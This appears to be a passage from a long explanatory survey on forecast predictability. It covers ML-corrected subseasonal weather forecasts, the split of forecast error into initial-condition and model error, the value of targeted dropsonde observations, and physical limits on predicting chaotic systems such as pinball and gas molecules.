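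Meteorologists call the range from two to six weeks ahead subseasonal. The paper's main tests cover week three (days 19–25) and week four (days 26–32). The forecasts are for a whole week's average temperature, average air pressure and total rainfall, on a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart. For each quantity, the forecaster divides the historical range into five equally likely bins and gives a probability for each bin.

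The ranked probability score measures how far these probabilities were from what happened. Let Fₖ be the forecast probability that the week falls in one of the lowest k bins, and let Oₖ be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Then

RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)², for k = 1 to 4

RPSS = 1 − RPS/RPS(climatology).

The skill score, RPSS, is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is no better than assigning each bin its historical probability of 20%.

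Guan and colleagues trained a program to correct the probabilities from existing weather models. One part learns the errors in a model's past forecasts for a given place and time of year. The other blends the model's forecast with recent observations and climatology. The final forecast is the average of the two parts' outputs, and the program retrains every day on the data available by then.

For 2016–2024, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with its standard bias correction had skill scores of 0.07–0.10 for temperature, 0.06–0.11 for pressure and almost zero for rainfall. The new method raised the temperature scores by 26–37% and the pressure scores by 16–32%, and made rainfall forecasts consistently better than climatology. The widely reported doubling refers to ECMWF's machine-learning subseasonal model, whose average score in 2025 was 0.03.

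A skill score of about 0.06 is very low. A forecaster would score about 0.05 by changing the chances of the five bins from 20% each to 28, 24, 20, 16 and 12%, if these probabilities were perfectly reliable and tilted towards warm weeks as often as towards cold ones. Judah Cohen, the MIT climate scientist on the team, said in CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks*, "It sounds amazing, but again, the accuracy is modest."

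The improvement is well supported, because the method also worked on weather that had not yet happened. In 2025 ECMWF started the AI Weather Quest, a competition with weekly real-time forecasts. From September to November, the team's entry came first for all three variables in both weeks. It beat 34 other teams, six national and international forecasting centres and three versions of ECMWF's learned model. For rainfall it scored 0.06–0.07, while all six centres did worse than climatology. ECMWF also named the Microsoft-led team the winner of the following season, from December to February.

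*Insights from the AI Weather Quest*, by the competition's organisers (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026), reports that machine-learning corrections to physics-based forecasts achieved the highest skill of any approach in the first season. The winning entry depended on a physics-based model, because it combined corrected versions of ECMWF's ensemble and of another system that itself starts from that ensemble.

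These results do not contradict chaos theory. Buizza and Leutbecher had already found some skill for eight-day average temperatures more than three weeks ahead in forecasts from 2012–13. The new method removes errors that a model repeats year after year and makes better use of recent observations, but it does not slow the growth of errors in the starting state.

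## Do forecasts fail because of the data or because of the model?

A forecast can fail because it starts from the wrong state or because the model then changes that state incorrectly. Both happen in every weather forecast, and no experiment has yet cleanly divided the resulting error between them. This is difficult mainly because a chaotic system of equations magnifies errors in the model in the same way as errors in the data.

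### Two errors in one equation

Let x̃(t) be the real atmosphere's path, translated into the model's variables, and let G(x) be the rate at which the model changes a state x. The initial-condition error, δ(0), is the gap between the assumed starting state and x̃(0). Model error is the difference between the model's rate of change and the real one at the same state:

s(t) = G(x̃(t)) − dx̃/dt.

Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Model error in weather forecasting*, show that while the total error δ is small, it approximately follows

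dδ/dt = Jδ + s

where the matrix J describes how the model stretches or shrinks small differences. The source term s adds new error all the time, even to a forecast that started perfectly. The growth term Jδ magnifies whatever error is already there, wherever it came from.

With a single variable, a constant growth rate a and a constant source s, the solution is

δ(t) = (δ(0) + s/a) e^(at) − s/a.

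After a few doublings the last term hardly matters, and the error depends only on the sum δ(0) + s/a. Suppose errors double every two days. One forecaster has a perfect model but starts with an error of 5 metres in the 500 hPa height. Another starts with no error, but its model adds 1.7 metres of error a day. After one day their errors are about 7 and 2 metres, which are easy to tell apart. After six days the errors are about 40 and 34 metres, and it is hard to tell from their size which forecaster has the faulty model.

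In practice, data errors and model errors are mixed from the start. Each analysis builds on a short forecast, so a poor model also produces a poorer starting state. Starting states can also offset model errors, as those that Vonich and Hakim optimised for GraphCast partly do. Orrell and colleagues add that no starting state is strictly correct for a model that leaves out much of the real atmosphere.

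### Comparing forecasts with forecasts

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, found a way to measure the growth term using forecasts that ECMWF had already made. Each pair of successive forecasts is in effect a twin experiment that needs no extra model runs. For example, ECMWF forecasts Friday's weather on both Wednesday and Thursday. Wednesday's run includes a forecast for Thursday, while Thursday's run starts from that day's analysis. The same model carries these two slightly different states forward to Friday, so comparing the gap between them on Friday with the gap on Thursday shows how fast the model magnifies differences.

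Lorenz used the 500 hPa height in forecasts up to ten days long, for 100 days from 1 December 1980. The smallest average gap between forecasts, 25 metres, took about three and a half days to double. Larger gaps grew more slowly and levelled off at around 110 metres. He described this with

dE/dt = aE − bE²

where E is the size of the gap. The first term gives exponential growth, and the second stops it at E = a/b, when the two forecasts resemble each other no more than two random weather maps do. The best fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors.

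Real forecast errors grew about twice as fast as differences of the same size between forecasts. Lorenz treated the excess as a measure of how much the model could still improve. The excess shrank when he statistically corrected the model's average and variability and looked only at the northern hemisphere, where observations were more plentiful. There, real errors would have had to grow about a quarter more slowly to match the growth of differences between forecasts. He estimated that a better model could eventually make ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, even if one-day forecasts did not improve. Halving the one-day error would add another two days.

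Lorenz called this the optimistic view. The pessimistic view was that more realistic models would also magnify errors faster, so the best achievable forecast would get worse even as actual forecasts improved. This has partly happened. Lorenz estimated that errors doubled in 1.85 days in the northern winter, and later estimates were shorter.

Forecasts have nevertheless gained about a day per decade, or more than four days since the winter Lorenz studied. He estimated that a perfect model could have added only about three days to a seven-day forecast, so some of the gain must have come from smaller errors on day one. This is compatible with Magnusson and Källén's 2013 finding that better starting states and better models had contributed about equally to the progress of past decades, as summarised in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error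 variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019). ECMWF's 500 hPa forecasts improved fastest between 1995 and 2005, when it introduced new methods for combining observations with a model and made better use of satellite data. In *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, Magnusson (2026) applies Lorenz's method to recent forecasts and finds that considerable errors remain near the ground.

Lorenz's method assumes that small differences grow as fast in the model as in the atmosphere. *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports that very small errors grow more slowly than this in the learned models it tested, so Lorenz's method could overstate how much these models can still improve.

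### Could any starting state have worked?

Orrell and colleagues used a more direct test, shadowing. A model shadows the weather for as long as at least one of its possible paths stays within a chosen distance of the real one. Suppose that distance matches the uncertainty in the observations. If such a path exists, a better starting state could have kept the forecast accurate. If none exists, the model is at fault. Gilmour recommended shadowing times in a 1998 thesis, *Nonlinear model evaluation*, because the usual measure, average error, can fail to distinguish a model that is sensitive to its starting state from one that is wrong.

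Orrell and colleagues first illustrated the effect of model error with Lorenz's three equations. They set the heating parameter r to 28 in the "real" system and 28.1 in the model, then started the model from 500 states within 0.01 of the true one. By time 0.08, less than a tenth of the Lyapunov time, all 500 paths were more than 0.01 away from the true path. With the correct r, some stayed close.

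A full search is expensive for a weather model, so the team derived a shortcut. They started a series of short forecasts from successive analyses and added up the errors as vectors. They called the size of the total the drift, d. If the model neither stretches nor shrinks differences, the best strategy is to start half the drift away on one side of the real path and finish half the drift away on the other. The smallest distance r within which a model can be expected to shadow is therefore roughly

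r = d/2.

Orrell and colleagues applied this to ECMWF's operational model in the winter of 1999–2000, using an energy measure that combined winds and temperatures north of 30°N. The drift was 138 units after six hours and 315 after a day, while the starting differences in ECMWF's ensemble were about 45 units. By this estimate, the model could shadow the analysis within 45 units for only about four hours. For three days, the drift closely matched the total forecast error. It grew roughly as the square root of time, as a sum of daily errors in nearly unrelated directions would. The team concluded that model error dominated the first 72 hours, and that errors magnified by chaos became about as large after five days.

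This conclusion is less secure than the shadowing idea because the calculation treats the analysis as the truth. If each analysis had an independent error of 45 units, even a perfect six-hour forecast would miss the next analysis by about 64 units. That is less than half of the measured 138, but analysis errors a little over twice as large could account for the full amount. Orrell and colleagues acknowledge that analysis error alone can produce non-exponential growth. Bednář and Kantz (2024), in *Analysis of model error in forecast errors*, suggest another possible reason for such growth, that errors may grow at different rates on different scales. The square-root curve is therefore weak evidence of model error.

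The result also depends on the measure. For the 500 hPa height, the square-root part usually dominated for only about a day. Orrell and colleagues reply that this height describes a single level and misses errors that will later spread to it from above and below. They searched for real shadowing paths only for two coarser models, using a finer model in place of the atmosphere. The best paths they found were 114 and 82 units off after two days, consistent with their shortcut. They left the same search with the operational model and the real analysis for later work.

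*The geometry of model error* distinguishes models whose attractor is in the wrong place from models whose paths move in the wrong direction. It reports that an operational forecasting system behaves much like simple examples such as Lorenz's equations. In *Chaos and Climate*, Annan and Connolley (2005) make a milder claim than Orrell and colleagues, that every weather model's errors will make it diverge from reality within a few days, however accurate its starting conditions.

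### Swapping the starting states

Another approach is to run one centre's model from another centre's analysis. Magnusson and colleagues did this with a model from the US agency NOAA. Every five days for a year, starting in August 2015, they ran it once from ECMWF's analysis and once from the American weather service's. They compared these two forecasts with each centre's own forecast and checked all four against the British Met Office's analysis, so that neither centre had an advantage.

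The NOAA model did about as well as ECMWF's five to seven days ahead when both started from ECMWF's analysis, its estimate of the starting state, although the two models are very different. Both did better than the forecasts that started from the American analysis. The starting state mattered more than the model for the typical error in 500 hPa height for at least eight days, and for rainfall for five days. The model mattered more for the mean error, a persistent tendency to forecast values that are too high or too low.

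Errors in the starting data can ruin a forecast. On 7 March 2016, ECMWF issued its worst six-day forecast of the year for Europe. The NOAA model made a similar error when started from ECMWF's analysis, its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and a much smaller one when started from the American analysis. Over North America, however, the model had more influence on which days had bad forecasts. The models' forecasts diverged fastest when low-pressure troughs crossed the Rockies, probably because the models represent the drag of mountains on the wind differently.

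Magnusson and colleagues rank the two sources of error but don't give percentages, which a swap experiment could not really provide. The swap measures how much forecasts differ when only the model or only the starting analysis changes, so it misses errors that both models share. Two equally bad models would make model error look unimportant. Magnusson and colleagues caution that their result reflects two models of similar quality, and that each analysis depends partly on the model used to produce it. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Orrell and colleagues' claim about the first three days.

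Later studies compared different models started from the same atmospheric state. *Skill of Medium-Range Forecast Models Using the Same Initial Conditions* (Magnusson, Ackerley and colleagues, 2022) covers ten-day forecasts from seven models on 122 dates. *Machine Learning in NWP* (Magnusson, 2024) compares five learned models, all started from ECMWF's analysis, which is its estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Such comparisons can be used to rank models but not to measure how much a better analysis would improve forecasts.

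ECMWF's AIFS makes smaller medium-range errors than its IFS when both start from the same analysis. Smoothing may explain part of this lead, but the rest is error that the IFS could have avoided with the same data. In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz see the greatest potential for improvement in data assimilation, the procedure that produces the analysis, and estimate that the limit of predictability lies about a week beyond today's forecasts. Data assimilation uses both observations and a model, so they are not blaming the data alone.

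### The hawkmoth effect

Ensembles allow for an uncertain starting state, but Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices*, argue that this remedy fails if the model's equations are even slightly wrong. They imagine apprentices who lack some of the demon's knowledge, and show how probability forecasts can mislead when they come from a slightly wrong version of the logistic map, a standard example of chaos that turns x into 4x(1 − x). Supporters of the argument call this problem the hawkmoth effect, a counterpart to the butterfly effect, with the small error in the model rather than in the starting state.

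A short calculation shows how it works. Let m = 4x(1 − x). The forecaster's model replaces x with m at each step, while the true system replaces x with

m − 0.02m(1 − m).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. Starting from exactly the same state, they give:

| Step | Model | True system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.272 |
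| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.660 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

If the forecaster knows the starting state only to within 0.0001 and runs an ensemble that covers this range, every run lies between 0.37 and 0.43 at step eight, but the true state must lie between about 0.91 and 0.95. The forecaster gives no chance to the upper half of the interval, where the system is certain to be. A more accurate measurement would narrow the forecast but leave it in the same wrong place. By step 14 the runs have spread over the whole interval, so the forecast no longer rules out the true state.

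Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, respond that the claim would undermine much of climate science if it were true. They examine two arguments for it, one of which relies on theorems about the topology of dynamical systems. Such theorems concern whether a continuous deformation can match all the paths of a system to those of a slightly altered one. For many chaotic systems it cannot, but this doesn't show how large a forecast's errors will be or how soon they will matter, so it is a poor basis for general scepticism about models.

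The logistic example is also less damaging than it looks, because the forecaster allowed for an error of 0.0001 in the starting state but ignored a model error up to 50 times as large. Adding a random nudge of up to 0.005 at each step would have made the forecast vague sooner, but the ensemble would have been wide enough to include the true path. ECMWF does something similar when it randomly varies its formulas for small-scale processes. This approach requires a fair idea of how large the model error is, and Orrell and colleagues warn that varying a model's parameters may not make up for a flaw in its structure. They suggest checking whether real ensembles still enclose the analysis after a few days.

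A slightly wrong model can also give good long-run averages. The two rules in the table have nearly the same long-run statistics, even though their paths separate within a few steps. Annan and Connolley give a similar example with Lorenz's equations. Raising r from 26 to 28 shifts the average of z by the same amount as raising it from 28 to 30, so a small error in r would cause only a small error in the average. They caution that this result does not apply directly to the real climate.

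The hawkmoth effect makes it dangerous to trust narrow probabilities from an untested model, but it does not make every imperfect model useless. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past probabilities with what happened and widen their ensembles if they have been overconfident, but nobody can yet do the same for a detailed projection of the local climate in 2100.

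## How much does extra atmospheric data buy?

Making the initial error ten times smaller could keep weather forecasts useful for up to about five days longer, but adding instruments reduces that error slowly. Over the oceans, where ordinary observations leave the largest gaps, extra measurements now typically reduce forecast errors by a few per cent. This extends lead time by an hour or two, though the forecast for a single storm occasionally improves much more. Most of the evidence comes from targeted observation, in which aircraft take measurements where they should most improve a particular forecast.

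### Choosing where to measure

The aircraft release dropsondes, small instrument packages that record temperature, wind, humidity and pressure as they fall. One flight can drop a few dozen at most, so location matters. A good location is one where the forecast is sensitive to atmospheric conditions that forecasters do not yet know well.

Adjoint models find the sensitive places. Let J be the forecast quantity of interest, such as the rain in northern California 36 hours from now. Let x₀ be the starting state, and let M be the matrix that turns a small change in x₀ into the resulting change in the forecast state x. Then

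∂J/∂x₀ = Mᵀ ∂J/∂x.

Multiplying by Mᵀ works backwards from the forecast to the start, so a single backward run shows how J depends on every number in the starting state. Vonich and Hakim used the same kind of gradient to adjust GraphCast's starting states. *Atmospheric River Reconnaissance*, a programme page from the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) in San Diego, includes a map of how a forecast of Californian rain depends on the starting state. The forecast depended most on moisture in the core of the approaching storm, and much less on temperature or wind.

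Singular vectors are the starting patterns v that grow the most by forecast time, maximising ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. For targeting, forecasters count only the growth inside the region they care about. In ten Pacific cases that Cardinali and Buizza (2003) studied in *Forecast skill of targeted observations*, the ten fastest-growing patterns accounted for 44% of the forecast error on average, and the next ten added only 3%. But the usual calculation of singular vectors ignores how well existing observations cover a place.

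Ensemble methods take both conditions into account. If the runs disagree about the wind at some place, forecasters do not know it well. If the runs with stronger wind there also bring more rain two days later, the rain forecast is sensitive to it. Let s be the spread of the wind across the ensemble, r its correlation with the later rain, and o the instrument's error. Measuring the wind then reduces the variance of the rain forecast by the fraction

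r²s² / (s² + o²).

Suppose a dropsonde measures wind to within 1 metre per second, and the aircraft can reach one of three places:

| Place | Spread of the wind (m/s) | Correlation with the rain | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 29% |
| B | 4 | 0.2 | 4% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 7% |

The aircraft should go to A. The wind at B is the most uncertain but hardly affects the rain. The wind at C affects the rain as much as the wind at A does, but forecasters already know it well. If the ensemble's rain forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 mm, measuring the wind at A would reduce it to about 17 mm.

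The US Winter Storm Reconnaissance programme applied the same idea to whole flight tracks, as Hamill, Yang and colleagues (2013) describe in *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data on Mid-latitude Numerical Weather*. Forecasters chose a threatening storm up to a week ahead. Software then used ensembles from three forecasting centres to estimate how much each candidate track would reduce the forecast error. The forecasters had to request the flight two days in advance, so they chose the track using a forecast of conditions at flight time.

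### The early campaigns

The Fronts and Atlantic Storm-Track Experiment (FASTEX) tested targeted observations in real time in January and February 1997. Cardinali and Buizza cite an average error reduction of 15% in the height of pressure surfaces, based on only four cases.

In early 1998, five NORPEX aircraft released almost 700 dropsondes over the Pacific in 27 days. The dropsondes were 100 to 250 km apart and were meant to improve forecasts for the US West Coast one to three days ahead. Cardinali and Buizza reran ten of the cases with and without the dropsonde data, which improved the forecast in seven. Cardinali and Buizza attribute the modest result mainly to where the dropsondes fell. Measured by energy, an average of only 6% of the change the dropsondes made to the analysis was in the ten fastest-growing patterns. The reruns also left out the dropsondes' humidity readings, which were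 inconsistent, but forecasts of Californian rain now seem to depend most on moisture.

Results from the first seasons of Winter Storm Reconnaissance looked better. *The effect of targeted dropsonde observations during the 1999 winter storm reconnaissance* (2000) reports that the dropsonde data improved 18 of 25 forecasts, worsened five and hardly changed two. The largest errors in surface pressure fell by 10–20%. The flights became a routine operation in 2001.

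More campaigns took place under THORPEX, a ten-year international programme to improve forecasts of dangerous weather. Majumdar (2016), in *A Review of Targeted Observations*, puts the typical gain outside the tropics at less than 10%. Forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks usually improved. Individual cases varied widely. Langland (2005), in *Issues in targeted observing*, mentions error reductions of up to 50%, while Irvine and colleagues (2009) found a clear improvement in only two of five cases, by at most about 5% of the one-day forecast error.

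### The same data in an empty ocean and a full one

The early campaigns had few cases, which the organisers often picked because the weather looked interesting. The organisers also rarely tested whether observing a random patch of ocean would have worked as well. Buizza, Cardinali and colleagues at ECMWF avoided these problems in *The value of targeted observations* (2007) by using ordinary observations instead of special flights. For 183 days in the winter of 2003–04 and the summer of 2004, they calculated a target area from singular vectors, drew a random area of the same size, and added or removed the observations in each.

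For the winter, the typical errors of two-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height over western North America were:

| Pacific observations used | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 m |
| Random area only | 23.2 m |
| Target area only | 19.9 m |
| All except the target area | 18.1 m |
| All except the random area | 17.1 m |
| All | 17.0 m |

With no other observations over the ocean, the target observations reduced the error by 7.6 metres and extended the forecast by 13.5 hours. When all other observations were included, the same data reduced the error by only 1.1 metres and extended the forecast by two hours. ECMWF's two-day errors were falling by about 3.6% a year at the time, so that smaller gain equalled roughly one year of ordinary progress.

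Targeting observations clearly beat choosing areas at random over the Pacific in winter but barely did so over the Atlantic. In the Pacific summer, forecasts were slightly better without the random area's data, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The largest effects came when tropical cyclones moved north and merged with the mid-latitude flow. Over eight such days in August 2005, removing the target observations raised forecast errors over Europe by 12.9%.

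Buizza and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on what new observations could add. This assumes that the new observations resemble the ones they removed, and dropsonde data may not. UCAR's *Looking to the Pacific, scientists improve forecasts of atmospheric rivers* explains that flights help most under cloud, where satellites measure poorly, so a dropsonde there may add more than an average satellite reading.

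### Why the 2011 flights made no visible difference

Hamill and colleagues tested the Winter Storm Reconnaissance flights of January to March 2011, which released 776 dropsondes from bases in Alaska, Hawaii, Japan and Mississippi. They ran ECMWF's system for the whole period twice, with and without the dropsondes, using about ten million other observations in both runs. They then compared the two sets of forecasts, from 12 hours to five days ahead, around the places where forecasters had expected severe weather.

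The difference was not statistically significant there or over North America as a whole, and rainfall forecasts showed no significant gain. Forecasts of storms that forecasters had marked as high priority did not visibly improve more than forecasts of other storms. The test even slightly favoured the dropsondes at short range, because it scored forecasts against an analysis that included dropsonde data.

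Hamill and colleagues suggest that satellites and commercial aircraft had filled many of the gaps in observations since the 1990s, and that better models and data assimilation left fewer errors to correct. The flights averaged about eight dropsondes each, which may have covered too little of each sensitive area. The targeting method also did not match ECMWF's assimilation scheme, though the team doubts that this was the main problem. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not separate them. It also could not rule out a small benefit, since a gain of one or two per cent is easy to miss in 98 cases.

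Tallapragada (2025) writes in *Impact of Atmospheric River Reconnaissance Dropsonde Data on NCEP Operational GFS Forecasts* that the paper led to the suspension of the Pacific flights.

### Flying into atmospheric rivers

Flights resumed in 2016 with the narrower purpose of observing atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring the US West Coast much of its rain and many of its floods. Reservoir managers need to know where an atmospheric river will come ashore, but even three days ahead, the typical position error is 400 km, according to CW3E. The Atmospheric River Reconnaissance programme grew from three missions in 2016 to 54 observing periods in the 2026 season, when 68 flights released 1,566 dropsondes. That is about 23 dropsondes per flight, nearly three times the number per flight in 2011.

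Tallapragada, who co-leads the programme, compared American forecasts with and without its data. In 2022–23 the dropsondes improved forecasts of heavier rain in California by about 12%, which he equates to eight years of normal progress. In 2023–24 they improved forecasts of heavier rain across the western states by only 1.6–3.2%, depending on the threshold and the score. The error in five-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height, over a region from the central Pacific to the Atlantic coast, fell from 49.6 to 48.6 metres. If errors at that range grow by 30% a day, this improvement extends the forecast by just under two hours.

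The 12% figure comes from the region and the rainfall amounts that improved most, so the later season is probably a better guide to the usual benefit. But some individual gains are large. After a series of flights in January 2021, the five-day rainfall forecast was as accurate as a two-day forecast made without the dropsonde data.

CW3E's *Impacts of atmospheric river reconnaissance dropsondes on ECMWF Integrated Forecasting System precipitation* (2025) reports similar tests with ECMWF's model, which had shown no benefit in 2011. Over the 2023 and 2024 seasons, Californian rainfall forecasts improved 24–36 hours ahead and, more strongly, 72–96 hours ahead. The researchers suspect that aircraft based in California produced the earlier gain and aircraft in Hawaii, whose data take longer to affect the coast, produced the later one. The American model improved over the same two periods in 2023,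 so a quirk of one model probably doesn't explain the pattern, although the two tests weren't independent because they shared the same storms and dropsondes.

The new results do not show that the 2011 experiment was wrong. The later flights dropped more instruments into a kind of storm that satellites observe poorly, and their average benefit is still small.

### Withholding data and sharing out credit

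All these comparisons withhold data, a method meteorologists call data denial. It directly measures what forecasters would lose without an instrument, but it requires weeks of extra analyses and forecasts for each instrument tested.

An adjoint model offers a cheaper estimate. Let dᵢ be the difference between observation i and the value that the previous forecast gave for it. Let K be the matrix of weights that turns these differences into corrections to the starting state, and g the sensitivity of the next day's forecast error to that state. Observation i then changes the forecast error by approximately

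dᵢ (Kᵀg)ᵢ

and a negative value means that it helped. One calculation gives a value for every observation.

The two methods can disagree widely when instruments overlap. Suppose a forecast temperature is typically off by 1 °C, and two thermometers at the same spot each have an independent error of 0.1 °C. Together they remove 99.5% of the error variance, and the adjoint method gives each about half of the credit. But withholding one only raises the typical error from 0.07 to 0.10 °C, because the other still removes 99% of the variance by itself. The adjoint method divides credit among the instruments in use, whereas withholding measures the effect of losing one, so withholding is the better test for deciding whether to pay for another flight.

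Adjoint estimates and withholding experiments cover different periods. The adjoint estimate assumes that small changes grow linearly, so forecasters usually apply it to the first day or so of a forecast. A long withholding experiment also includes the error that builds up as each poorer forecast feeds into the next analysis.

Hamill and colleagues mention a possible example from Ronald Gelaro of NASA, who told them that an adjoint estimate showed a large benefit from dropsondes in several cases in 2012. Nobody had yet checked this by rerunning the forecasts without the dropsonde data. In earlier work on three forecasting systems, Gelaro and colleagues had found that only slightly more than half of the observations improved the 24-hour forecast. Every measurement contains some random error, so even a useful type of instrument often makes a forecast worse. Most of the total benefit came from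 very many observations that each helped a little.

### How much data does another day take?

The formula for choosing a target also shows why each additional observation helps less. In the example above, the first dropsonde at A removes 29% of the variance in the rain forecast. A second one at the same place raises the total only to 32%, and no number of them could remove more than 36%, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from elsewhere. Satellite observations have already provided many of the easy gains over the oceans.

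Better data assimilation can raise the value of the whole observing network while lowering the value of an additional observing flight. Buizza and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised curve for two of ECMWF's methods. The newer method extracts more from the first few observations because it uses the model to spread their information through space and time, so later observations add less.

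Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the amount of data needed to extend a forecast grows exponentially with the number of days gained. If measurement errors are independent, the error in the starting state falls at best with the square root of the number of observations. Doubling the data everywhere then reduces the error by 29%. When errors double every two days, this extends the forecast by one day, and each further day requires another doubling. Ten extra days would take about a thousand times as much data.

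Targeting observations can improve on this rate for a particular storm, because only the fast-growing part of the error needs correcting. For the weather as a whole, the estimate is probably too optimistic. Nearby satellite readings tend to share errors, so averaging more of them does not remove those errors. Extra data also do not remove errors in the forecast model, and once the remaining errors are confined to small scales, they double much faster than every two days.

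## How precisely can the state of a physical system be known at all?

More observations shrink the starting error of a forecast, but slowly and at great expense. Even perfect instruments would leave some error. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that an object cannot have both an exact position and an exact speed. Molecules in air and water move at random, and distant matter exerts small forces that nobody can block or fully account for. A chaotic system magnifies these uncertainties until they limit every forecast. They ruin a forecast of an air molecule's motion in about a billionth of a second, but in most larger systems ordinary errors ruin the forecast long before these uncertainties would.

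### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which researches the future of artificial intelligence, used a simplified pinball machine to argue that chaos limits even a superintelligence. Three discs of radius R stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of width L between them. The ball rolls without friction on a flat board and loses no energy when it bounces. The player tries to keep it among the discs for as long as possible.

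Suppose two parallel paths lie a tiny distance d apart. They hit a disc at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so by the time the paths have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least (2L/R)d apart. Heninger takes R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, which makes the factor 5. After N bounces the uncertainty is therefore at least

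5ᴺ d.

If two paths start 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, about the width of an atom, they are 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. That exceeds the radius of a disc, so one path can hit a disc in the middle while the other misses it. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the game beyond 12 bounces.

The number 12 is less certain, because the calculation ignores the uncertainty in the ball's direction and treats the ball as a point. Uncertainty in direction makes the error grow faster. But a standard pinball is 27 mm wide, so it has less room to travel between bounces, which slows the growth. With both corrections, the uncertainty grows about three- or fourfold per bounce, and an atom-sized error takes 14 to 18 bounces to ruin the forecast.

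Heninger also argues that the uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. For a single electron that would be roughly right, but the quantum limit shrinks as mass increases. For an 80-gram ball that rolls 5 cm at a metre per second, the best compromise between uncertain position and uncertain speed is a blur of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. At Heninger's fivefold growth rate, the horizons are:

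| Starting uncertainty | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| Width of an atom | 12 |
| Quantum limit for the ball | 22 |

His main conclusion still holds, because predictions still can't extend past 22 bounces. Quantum mechanics doesn't remove this limit. Heninger explains that the ball's wave function starts as a narrow packet that follows the ordinary path and widens at the same rate as the classical uncertainty. Eventually it covers most of the board, and the theory gives only probabilities for where the ball will be.

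Good pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that return it predictably.

### A gram of matter on a distant star

Collisions between gas molecules magnify errors much faster than pinball does, because the molecules are tiny compared with the gaps between them. A molecule of air travels about 2,000 times its own radius before it hits another one, so by the pinball argument, each collision multiplies an error by about 4,000.

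In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel asked how moving a gram of matter by one centimetre on a star as distant as Sirius would affect the molecules of a gas on Earth. The move slightly changes the gravitational pull on every molecule. A uniform change would shift the whole gas together without affecting the collisions, so only differences in the change from one molecule to the next matter. In the billionth of a second between collisions, these differences shift neighbouring molecules relative to each other by roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁷ metres.

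The shift must grow by a factor of about 10⁹⁷ to become as large as a molecule. Each collision multiplies it by 4,000, so this takes 27 collisions, or about 25 billionths of a second. After that, molecules collide with different molecules than they would have if the gram had stayed where it was.

In 1978 the physicist Michael Berry replaced the gram with a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. He found that a forecaster who left out the electron's gravity would lose track of colliding molecules after a few dozen collisions (37 by the arithmetic above).

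Nobody can shield a gas from gravity, so Laplace's demon could not predict the motion of each molecule in a jar of air without knowing the contents of the whole universe. But the electron has no noticeable effect on the jar's pressure or temperature, which depend on averages over enormous numbers of molecules. Both calculations treat molecules as tiny hard balls with exact paths, which real molecules are not.

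### When does quantum uncertainty take over?

The physicists Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how many collisions it takes for quantum uncertainty to determine what an object hits next. They start with the smallest blur that the uncertainty principle allows. For an object of mass m that travels a distance l at speed v between collisions, the uncertainty in its aim is at least

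Δb = 2√(ħl/mv),

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Each collision multiplies this by 1 + 2l/r, where r is the object's radius. The number of collisions until the blur is as wide as the radius is then

n = ln(r/Δb) / ln(1 + 2l/r).

| System | Smallest uncertainty in aim (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Less than 1 |
| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Less than 1 |
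| Billiards | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 |

In air, the uncertainty is already about 18 times the radius of a molecule before the first collision, so Borel's molecules have no exact paths for a distant star to disturb. Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that the formula breaks down at this point, but it does so because the quantum effects are too large for it.

The billiards figure of eight collisions is probably too high, because it assumes that nothing disturbs the ball between collisions. Random impacts from air molecules would push a rolling ball off course by very roughly 10⁻¹² metres in a second. That is about 20,000 times the quantum blur, and it reduces the horizon to about six collisions. If the motion of air is quantum-random, no amount of knowledge would remove this noise.

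Albrecht and Phillips claim that all successful practical uses of probability have a quantum origin. Laplace had traced probability to ignorance, and they think everyday ignorance is quantum uncertainty that has grown large. Their main example is a coin toss. The timing of human nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, partly because of quantum randomness in how proteins in the nerve cells jostle in water. They calculate that this variation changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails.

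However, the toss in this calculation is unusual. The coin is one centimetre wide, leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, spins more than 600 times a second and would rise about five metres. At 40 turns a second, which is closer to an ordinary toss, the same variation in timing would change the coin's rotation by only about 3% of a turn. Variation in how hard people flick the coin probably matters more, and Albrecht and Phillips don't trace that back to quantum events. They admit that they have neglected significant factors and call the calculation a plausibility argument.

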